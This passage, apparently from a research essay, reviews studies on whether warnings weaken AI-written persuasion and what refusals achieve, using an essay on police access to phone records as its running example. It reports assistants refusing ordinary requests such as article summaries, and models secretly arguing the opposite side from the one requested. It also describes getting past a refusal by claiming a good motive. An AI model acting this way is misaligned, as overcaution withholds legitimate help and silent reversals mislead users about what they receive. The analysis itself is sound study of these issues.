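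The warning reduced attitude change by 1.81 points in the housing study and by 3.23 points in the second study, where the estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. Some participants in the second study also learned which conclusion the AI had been told to defend. Their reduction was 3.50 points, so naming the conclusion, which is obvious in an essay anyway, had no detectable additional effect.

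Orchinik and Rand pooled these results in two ways. The reduction was 48.1% when measured as a percentage of the change without a warning (95% interval: 36.8% to 59.5%), and 2.06 points when measured in points (0.73 to 3.40). Participants who saw no warning moved by 8.42 points on average, so the 2.06-point reduction is about a quarter of that change, compared with 48.1% in the first estimate.

The two figures are compatible because the averages weight the studies differently. Suppose people move 4 points without a warning in a housing study and 12 points in a study of other topics, and the warning halves both, for reductions of 2 and 6 points. If the housing estimate is much more precise, it might get 90% of the weight when the researchers pool the reductions, which gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 points. That is only 30% of 8, the plain average of 4 and 12. Something similar probably happened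 here, since the pooled 2.06 is close to the 1.81 from the larger study.

If the phone-records essay raises support by 4 points, halving the effect and subtracting 2.06 points both leave about 2 points, so the choice between them hardly matters. For a chatbot that moves people 10 points, halving leaves about 5 points and subtracting leaves about 8.

The 8.42 points may also include changes that the AI did not cause. The AI argued against each participant's starting view, except for people near the middle of the scale, and no comparison group discussed an unrelated topic. Ordinary drift between two answers, such as a careless 95 followed by a lower number, is therefore counted as persuasion. Drift affects warned and unwarned people equally, so it does not bias the difference in points between them, but it does distort the percentage by which a warning reduces persuasion. If 2 of 8 points were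 drift and a warning removed 4, the warning would have cut persuasion by two-thirds (4 / 6), not by half (4 / 8).

The results may also be biased in the opposite direction. Participants could guess from the warning what the researchers were studying, and some may have moved the slider less to show that they hadn't been fooled. The housing study partly guarded against this by also measuring a decision about a $100 donation.

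Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which was not significant. The warning seems to have made people more wary of persuasion without making them distrust AI. It also worked better than the warnings given to people writing with a slanted assistant, which made no measurable difference.

### Saying whose side the source is on

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how claims that an AI model leans left or right affect its influence. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

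Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also read about political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Nancy Pelosi for Republicans, Donald Trump for Democrats). The facts and photographs were genuine, but each group saw only those that would annoy its members.

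People who saw no warning moved 1.20 points towards the economists on a scale from 0 to 4. The longer warning reduced this shift by 28% (16% to 40%), to 0.86 points, and the shorter warning reduced it by 23%. The longer warning also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned their original belief from 34.4% to 22.1%.

The conversation transcripts suggest how this happened. People who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued back more, with little sign of greater dismissiveness, although the researchers had expected that some might stop listening. They also became slightly less trusting of AI chatbots and less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions. Orchinik and Rand did not find this drawback with their warning.

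Another group read a general notice that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. The notice reduced persuasion by about 2%, with an interval from a 12% increase to a 17% reduction. Many AI products already carry a similar mild notice.

The AI in this experiment argued for the expert consensus, so the partisan warning helped people keep beliefs that were probably mistaken. An AI assistant is unlikely to attach such a warning to its own essay, but a politician who dislikes the essay's conclusion can easily issue one. The warning might make the essay less persuasive by the same amount regardless of its quality.

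### Where the results conflict

Warning people that an AI will try to change their minds does not always make it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and by 9.1 points among participants who were warned, but the difference was not detectable. Presenting the conversation as a debate did not weaken the effect either.

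The table compares these results. For Gallegos, Costello and the general notice, each percentage is the difference in points divided by the average change without a caveat. A negative figure means the caveat increased persuasion.

| What people learned | Source | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | −1% (−20% to 18%) |
| AI can be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2% (−12% to 17%) |
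| The AI will try to change your mind | Costello and colleagues | 16% (−23% to 56%) |
| The AI leans towards the other party (longer warning) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% (16% to 40%) |
| AI can have motives and select its facts | Orchinik and Rand | 46% (33% to 58%) |

Chance could explain much of the conflict between the results on announced intent. Only 132 people in the conspiracy study received the announcement, and the researchers could reliably detect only a reduction of more than half. The study's 16% and the 46% for the general warning differ by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 40 points. According to the study's analysis, the announcement probably didn't remove more than half of the effect, but it could easily have removed a third.

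If the difference is real, the topic may explain part of it. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, whereas most of the questions in the warning study involved values as well as facts. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. However, whether tax cuts pay for themselves is also a factual question, and the partisan warning made the AI's arguments on it less persuasive.

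The strength of the evidence may also explain why some warnings reduce persuasion and others do not. If a warning makes people check an argument, a well-supported argument should remain persuasive. The AI had plenty of evidence against the conspiracy theories, and its effect fell to 3.8 points when the researchers told it to persuade without facts or reasoning. Combining that version with the announcement would have tested this explanation, but nobody did. But strong evidence does not protect an argument from every warning, since economists agreed with ChatGPT and it still lost more than a quarter of its influence.

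Wording seems the most promising explanation. The general notice about bias described a flaw that developers were trying to fix, and the announcement in the conspiracy study disclosed a goal. Orchinik and Rand's warning gave people a reason to think that the AI might be choosing its facts to mislead them. The partisan warning implied something similar, with the reader's own party as the target. A warning can work without naming a party, though, since the one with the largest effect mentioned none.

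A caveat on the phone-records essay that says only "AI can make mistakes" would therefore probably have very little effect. "This essay tries to persuade you and leaves out the other side" is closer to the warning that worked. The essay's subject, on which both sides have reasonable arguments, is also closer to that study's topics. To have an effect, the caveat should probably say what the essay leaves out.

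### Disliking AI persuasion and resisting it

People object to AI persuasion even though an AI label does little to protect them from it. In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue they cared about and imagine that a campaign on the other side wanted to contact them (*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 2026). The description varied in whether the contact was a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and in whether the campaign wanted to inform people or change their minds. The table shows how each feature changed the ratings, on seven-point scales.

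| Rating | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

The use of AI and the intention to persuade bothered people about equally overall, but for different reasons. People mainly saw AI as an improper way to campaign, while the intention to persuade felt like a threat to their freedom. Such a threat can provoke reactance, an urge to restore that freedom, which people can easily satisfy by keeping their original opinion. Someone who thinks it improper to use a chatbot can still accept its argument. This may be why warnings about purpose reduced persuasion in some experiments, while labels about authorship did not.

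The link is indirect, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to an imagined contact, not changes of opinion. Despite the dislike, people in both countries were about as willing to take part when the campaigner was a chatbot as when it was a human. The researchers had also expected people to object to persuasion by an AI more than the separate effects of persuasion and AI would suggest. They found no sign of this in the United States, and in Britain people objected somewhat less than those effects would suggest on several measures.

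### Warnings before there were chatbots

Psychologists studied forewarning for decades before AI labels existed. In *Forewarned and Forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) reviewed experiments in which participants were warned of a message before reading or hearing it. The warnings generally made people more resistant to persuasion. In an earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies, which Wood and Quinn cite, the average reduction in persuasion was equivalent to a correlation of 0.18.

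A warning can work in two ways. If it gives the subject and position of the message, people can rehearse their own arguments before the message starts. If it tells them only that someone will try to persuade them, they can't rehearse specific arguments, but they may feel reactance or read the message more critically.

In two 1977 experiments on rehearsal, Petty and Cacioppo told participants the topic and position of a coming message and had them list their thoughts before it arrived. Wood and Quinn calculated that the warnings reduced agreement by *d* = 0.74 in one experiment and 0.75 in the other. That would be about 18 points on a 100-point scale, several times the likely effect of the phone-records essay, so the figures cannot be applied directly to that essay. The experiments had only 120 and 45 participants, and their messages may have been much more persuasive than the essay.

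In two experiments from 1992, warnings reduced agreement by about 1.5 standard deviations, but this effect disappeared when a distraction between the warning and the message kept participants from thinking. The effect of a warning also depended on how much participants cared about the topic. In a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, a warning reduced agreement by *d* = 1.32 on a topic that affected participants and by 0.17, too little to distinguish from zero, on one that did not. The high-involvement groups had only about 20 people each, but the pattern recurs in several other studies.

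A caveat above the essay should therefore best help readers resist its argument when they care about privacy and have time to read without distraction. Readers who skim may see the caveat but not use it. Some warnings temporarily make people more favourable to the message's position. When a topic matters little to them, people who expect to hear from an expert often move towards the expert's position beforehand, apparently to avoid looking gullible later. This shift doesn't seem to last once the message arrives.

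### When the caveat comes last

If an assistant puts the caveat at the end of the essay, readers see it after they have taken in the arguments, and it may weaken the essay's effect only for a while. Researchers call any reason to doubt a message, such as this caveat, a discounting cue. In the sleeper effect, people remember the message but stop connecting it with the cue, so the message persuades them more after some weeks than it did at first.

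Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, trace the idea of a sleeper effect to a Second World War Army film that changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Yale students who read articles from distrusted sources such as *Pravda* also became more persuaded over four weeks. People in such studies could often still name the source when asked, but it no longer came to mind when they thought about the subject.

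Other researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect until Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues worked out the conditions for it in 17 experiments, published in 1988. It appeared reliably when people noted the important arguments, saw the discounting cue (a reason to doubt the message) after the message, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the source was. When the cue came first, the effect mostly did not appear. The researchers proposed that the message and the cue act like two opposing messages, and that the influence of the later one fades faster.

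Across all the studies that Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, the average rise was only 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. But most of those studies put the cue before the message. The rise was larger when the cue came after the message, when both the cue and the message had a strong initial effect, and when people were able or motivated to think about the arguments.

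Two 1978 experiments by Charles Gruder and colleagues are especially relevant because most of the cues were disclaimers. After reading a text, for example one in favour of a four-day working week, participants read that its conclusion was wrong, or read something that provoked reactance, or both. In three of the seven groups, the cue removed the text's effect almost completely, and opinions later moved toward the text's conclusion by 0.39 to 0.44 standard deviations. In three others, the text still had an initial effect of 0.33 to 0.40 despite the cue, and opinions later moved toward its conclusion by at most 0.17. The seventh group was in between.

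The initial effect and the later rise add up to between 0.33 and 0.51 in every group. The cues seem to have delayed persuasion more than they prevented it. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, because both figures rely on the same first measurement, and a group that happened to score low that day would seem to rise later. Still, a caveat that looks very effective at first may lose the most effect over time.

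Suppose the phone-records essay raises support by 4 points, or by only 2 when it ends with a caveat. A month later, the effect on readers who saw no caveat has halved to 2 points. The effect on readers who saw the caveat may still be 2 points if they have stopped connecting it with the essay. The caveat would then no longer make a difference, but this would be easy to miss because those readers' support hadn't risen during the month.

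The effect of a caveat at the top should last longer than that of one at the end because readers can discount the arguments as they read. *The continued influence effect and situation models* argues that if people learn early whether a source is credible, that information shapes the picture they build of what happened. If they learn it late, they store it separately from that picture, and the connection between the two weakens with time.

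Labels on false news stories seem to have a similar weakness. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings helped people briefly but that partisan bias later returned. According to the same article, someone who sees a story again without its tag, perhaps because a friend sent it, may then believe it. The four AI experiments on caveats measured opinions immediately after the message or conversation, so they cannot show how long any reductions lasted.

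### From a chat window to a copied essay

Only Gallegos and colleagues tested caveats on a written message. The other three experiments used conversations, in which the AI can answer a suspicious person's objections. A warning that prompts readers to argue back might weaken an essay more than a chatbot, because the essay can't reply. But a warning might also have less effect in a newspaper, where readers may skip a line in italics, than in an experiment, where participants see it on their screen just before a conversation they have agreed to have. Costello and colleagues found that a single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, which suggests that the two formats work in partly similar ways, but they did not test the announcement on the single message.

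Many readers of a copied essay may also never see the caveat. A police association has good reason to delete it, given how much people dislike AI outreach and open attempts to persuade them. An assistant could make the caveat harder to remove by writing it into the argument, for instance by stating in the opening sentence that the essay presents only the case for police access. But the user can easily ask for a version without that sentence.

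Newspapers and online platforms could add their own label, which the person who requested the essay could not remove. But they would first have to find out that an AI wrote the essay, and they would usually know even less about what it left out. Legislation has also focused on authorship. Gallegos and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act and two bills in the US Congress, which all call for labels that identify AI-generated content. A reader of the copied essay might learn from such a label that an AI wrote it, but not that it leaves out the case for privacy.

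## What refusals do to the person who asked and to everyone else

If an AI refuses to write an essay, the user has nothing to share, whereas a user who gets an essay with a caveat can delete the caveat before sharing it. But a refusal keeps such an essay from potential readers only if the user gives up instead of getting one elsewhere. The user might also resent the refusal and end up supporting the policy the essay would have defended more strongly than before.

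### How many readers a refusal protects

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people ask for essays arguing for warrantless phone searches, and that each essay would have 100 readers. If an essay raises support by 4 points and half of that remains after a month, the total effect is 100 × 100 × 4 × 0.5 = 20,000 points. If an assistant refuses all 100 requests and a share *s* of the users find an equally persuasive replacement, the refusals prevent

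20,000 × (1 − *s*)

| Users who replace the essay | Readers who never see one | Effect prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 20,000 points |
| 50% | 5,000 | 10,000 points |
| 90% | 1,000 | 2,000 points |
| 99% | 100 | 200 points |

Some replacement essays will be less persuasive. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than people's own paragraphs did. Suppose 60 of the 100 users turn to another assistant, 30 write the essay themselves and raise support by 2.6 points instead of 4, and 10 give up. The refusals then prevent 2,000 points through the users who give up and 2,100 through the weaker essays (30 × 100 × 1.4 × 0.5), about a fifth of the original effect in total.

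Assistants rarely refuse all such requests, though. Claude Opus 4.1 had a refusal rate of roughly 5% in Anthropic's 2025 evaluation. At that rate, if users respond in the same way, refusals prevent only about 1% of the total effect.

Users who are refused can probably find another model that will comply, though it is unclear how many look for one. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article and a report on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot refused, and refused again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok wrote summaries without adding any warning. One person's request for summaries is weak evidence about persuasive essays, but SpeechMap's much larger audit also found a model that completed nearly all of the contentious requests it was given.

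Users may even get the essay from the assistant that refused it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent nine models requests that looked harmless, along with a good motive, a bad motive or none. The models often complied when the motive was good and held back when it was bad. A campaigner who claims to need the phone-records essay for a debating class might therefore get it on the second attempt, because the assistant cannot check that claim.

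### One essay or a thousand

If every capable assistant refused to write these essays, a student who wanted one would lose only an evening writing it. But a campaigner who wanted a thousand versions to submit under different names would have to settle for a few, because writing them all would take 1,000 hours at an hour each.

A campaigner who wants a thousand essays can find an assistant that complies as quickly as a student who wants one. Refusals by some companies may therefore stop a few students who don't bother to try another assistant, but hardly any campaigners. A company could instead limit how many versions of an essay one account can request. That wouldn't affect the student, although the campaigner could still use another company's assistant.

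A thousand versions of an essay don't bring a thousand times as many readers as one. Suppose one version in a newspaper reaches 10,000 people, and the other 999, scattered across local papers and comment sections, reach another 10,000 in total. Preventing those 999 would halve the number of people reached, and so would preventing only the newspaper version. The main advantage of mass production may be that it makes the policy look popular. Multiplying the number of readers by attitude change and persistence leaves out this effect.

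### Speeches that nobody was allowed to hear

*The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) describes an experiment that Ashmore, Ramchandra and Jones presented in 1971. Participants expected to hear a speech for a certain position, then learned that the dean had censored it. Compared with a control group, they moved towards the speech's position, whether or not they had agreed with it at first. The description does not give the size of the shift.

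Ashmore and colleagues attributed the shift to reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom, which the psychologist Jack Brehm had described in 1966. The participants couldn't make the dean allow the speech, but by adopting its position they could show they were still free to hold it.

They might also have disliked the dean. According to balance theory, people prefer to agree with those they like and disagree with those they dislike, so an unpopular censor would push them towards the censored view. Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold tested this in 1973 by naming either a popular or an unpopular group as the censor. Opinions moved towards the censored position in both cases, which favours reactance over balance theory. Some participants were told that the experimenter would overrule the censor and play the speech anyway. With their freedom to hear it restored, their opinions moved towards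 the speech's position if they disliked the censor and away from it if they liked the censor.

For their 1975 experiment, Worchel and colleagues recruited 194 students at the University of North Carolina. The students expected to hear a recording that argued either for banning police from campuses, which most students opposed, or for mixed dormitories, which most favoured. They then learned that a campus group had blocked the recording. The group was either the YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, which they disliked. Some students also heard that the group had just completed a two-year study of the subject. A second experimenter later asked for their opinions in what looked like an unrelated survey.

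The table shows how far each group's average was above or below the control group's, in points on a 21-point scale. Positive numbers mean more agreement with the censored speech.

| Who blocked the speech | Banning police | Mixed dormitories |
|---|---|---|
| Liked group with a study | −1.08 | 2.21 |
| Liked group without one | 4.02 | 2.35 |
| Disliked group with a study | 5.49 | 1.79 |
| Disliked group without one | 4.94 | 2.22 |

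Censorship backfired in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, a popular, well-informed censor blocked a view that students already rejected. The students became less eager to hear the speech, and their opinions did not change significantly.

The larger shifts equal 20 to 27 points on a 100-point scale, several times the likely effect of reading the phone-records essay. It is hard to believe that a speech nobody heard could change opinions that much. Each condition had fewer than 20 students, and the margin of error for each comparison is about 2 points either way on the 21-point scale. The control students also still expected to hear the speech when they gave their opinions. People who expect an attempt to persuade them often become more resistant, so part of the gap may come from resistance in the control group.

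Ng (2019) cites later evidence that attempts to censor television programmes can also backfire, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the size of the shifts in 1975.

### When a refusal feels like censorship

The students lost access to a finished speech and had no other way to hear it. Someone who asks an assistant for an essay already knows its conclusion and can write it themselves or try another assistant, so a refusal takes away much less of their freedom. The assistant is also more like a ghostwriter turning down a job than a dean stopping someone else from speaking.

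A refusal based on the essay's politics might feel like a ban to someone who relies on one assistant for all their writing. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* proposes a way to identify such refusals.

In this 2025 paper, researchers hide the political intent of a request, or erase political concepts from the model's internal representation of it, and check whether the model refuses less often. If it does, they treat the original refusals as a sign of political censorship. An assistant might fail a similar test if it refused to argue for letting police search phone records but agreed to argue for letting employers search work phones.

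Users can't run such tests, so they are more likely to judge a refusal by its wording, which is often moral. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason (for example, that the request was harmful), 23% gave no reason, and 6% cited the model's own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 apologised in at most 4%. The apologies may not have softened the message much, since Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots tend to moralise even after opening with an apology.

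Refusing on moral grounds blames the user, which could provoke more reactance than simply citing the company's rules. However, Li and colleagues did not measure how users reacted, and many of the requests in their study concerned crimes. Assistants may be more polite when they decline to write a political essay.

If a refusal works like censorship, its effect should depend on who asked. Police supporters resemble the students who already favoured mixed dormitories, so a refusal might make them slightly firmer in their views. A student who dislikes the policy and sees the assistant as a fair-minded expert resembles the students in the exceptional case, and might not change their mind at all.

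No published experiment seems to have measured support for a policy after an assistant refused to argue for it. Researchers could ask people to request the phone-records essay and randomly give them the essay, a brief refusal or a refusal with reasons. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, they would need about 2,450 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 2 points. By leaving another assistant open in the next browser tab, they could also see how many people who are refused get the essay there instead.

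Other people may hear of a refusal too. A police association could publish a screenshot under the headline "The essay AI won't let you read". Suppose 50,000 people see it, their support rises by an average of 0.2 points, and half of that lasts. The lasting increase totals 5,000 points, more than the 4,100 that 100 refusals prevented in the earlier example. These figures are invented, but they show that a very small backlash per person could outweigh the benefit of refusing if enough people hear about the refusal.

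### What users think of refusals

Studies of users' reactions to refusals mostly measure satisfaction. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of refusal. People found brief refusals that gave no reason the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate, and they generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

Zheng and colleagues had 480 Americans rate 3,840 replies while imagining a good or bad motive for each request. Some replies refused flatly, some explained the refusal, and some offered related information. Others complied partially, giving general information without useful details or an open refusal. People liked full compliance best, even when they imagined a bad motive. Partial compliance came next, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

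A partially compliant reply to the request for the phone-records essay might describe how location data can help detectives without arguing for dropping the warrant. Part of its appeal may come from hiding the refusal, since the researchers designed these replies to be vague but look cooperative. Participants rated each reply immediately and never had to use it. A student who discovered the night before a debate that her essay contained no argument might have preferred an honest refusal. The models rarely used partial compliance on their own, and the reward models that score replies during training often ranked it low.

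Actual users also dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see replies from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, refusals for technical reasons won 16%, and refusals for ethical reasons won 8%. Against ordinary replies, ethical refusals won only 4%. These refusals did better when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and specific to the request. Models don't refuse at random, so differences between the requests may explain part of the gap.

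None of these ratings is evidence about public opinion. A user who gives a refusal one out of seven for helpfulness may have the same view of police searches as before. The ratings also don't show how many people a refusal keeps from reading an essay, which could be thousands even if everyone hates the refusal, or none even if it is polite.

### Essays that argue for the wrong side

An assistant can also appear to comply but argue against the position the user requested. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested for this in a report that Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) led for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank. Greene and Shapiro generated 264 questions from news headlines and had four models argue for "yes" and for "no" on each, once as a direct answer and once as a social media post.

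No model refused outright, and more than 90% of the direct answers took the requested side. The posts did so less reliably. When asked to argue for "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek each wrote a post for "yes" 22% of the time. When asked to argue for "yes", GPT-4o took the opposite side 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. For Gemini and Grok, the rates were between 2% and 6%.

Some of these reversals involved civil liberties. GPT-4o reversed four of the five "no" posts about free speech. In one, it was asked to argue that suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would not infringe academic freedom, but it wrote that silencing educators undermines academic freedom. DeepSeek reversed five of the 11 "yes" posts about terrorism, a topic that included calls to ban the Free Palestine movement from public gatherings. But all four models took the requested side in every "yes" post on a topic that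 the researchers labelled authoritarian reform. The rates for individual topics are rough because each topic had few questions, with only one attempt at each.

Someone who requests a single essay will probably notice if it argues for the wrong side, but a campaigner who orders a thousand posts and publishes them automatically may not. If 780 posts each raise their readers' support by 4 points and 220 lower it by 4, the average effect is 0.78 × 4 − 0.22 × 4 = 2.24 points, 44% less than if every post had argued for the requested side. Refusing those 220 requests would have reduced the total effect by only 22%. The campaigner could avoid publishing reversed posts by having another model check each one. Reversals are probably also less common in essays, if essays resemble the direct answers more than the posts.

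Secretly changing a user's argument is harder to defend than refusing to write it. A user who is openly refused knows to look elsewhere, but one who unknowingly posts an essay that argues the opposite, because they didn't read it, has publicly taken a position they reject.

### Who goes without help

Companies whose AI assistants refuse to write some political essays can argue that nobody has a right to a ghostwriter. A user who wants to defend a ban on demonstrations is still free to write the essay alone, and the company avoids contributing to a cause it considers dangerous, even if the user finds another assistant. Refusals can also reduce harm somewhat, because some users give up and others write something less persuasive.

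Refusals burden some people more than others, though. A professional campaigner can write a good essay or find another assistant within minutes. A retired police officer who struggles with writing and wants to answer a privacy group in the local paper loses much more. If the assistant has already helped the privacy group, the refusal gives that group an advantage in the debate. El Touny raises a similar concern about people whose country or employer gives them access to only one assistant.

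Whether a model helps can also depend on when someone asks. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%, but the rates for particular topics changed without announcement. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Copying an encyclopedia involves no advocacy, so refusals can block information as well as persuasion.

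Unexplained refusals may also damage trust. When El Touny asked Copilot for a reason, it first cited blocked content without saying who had blocked it or why. In the 1975 experiment, students' average dislike of the YM-YWCA rose from 3.27 to 4.21 on a ten-point scale after it censored a speech. An assistant that refuses to help police supporters might similarly lose their trust on other subjects, including when it accurately tells them what the police are allowed to do.

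A company could reduce the unfairness by publishing a narrow rule, applying it to comparable requests from every political side and telling users which part of a request it won't fulfil. The retired officer could then ask for help with the rest, such as checking his facts or correcting his grammar.
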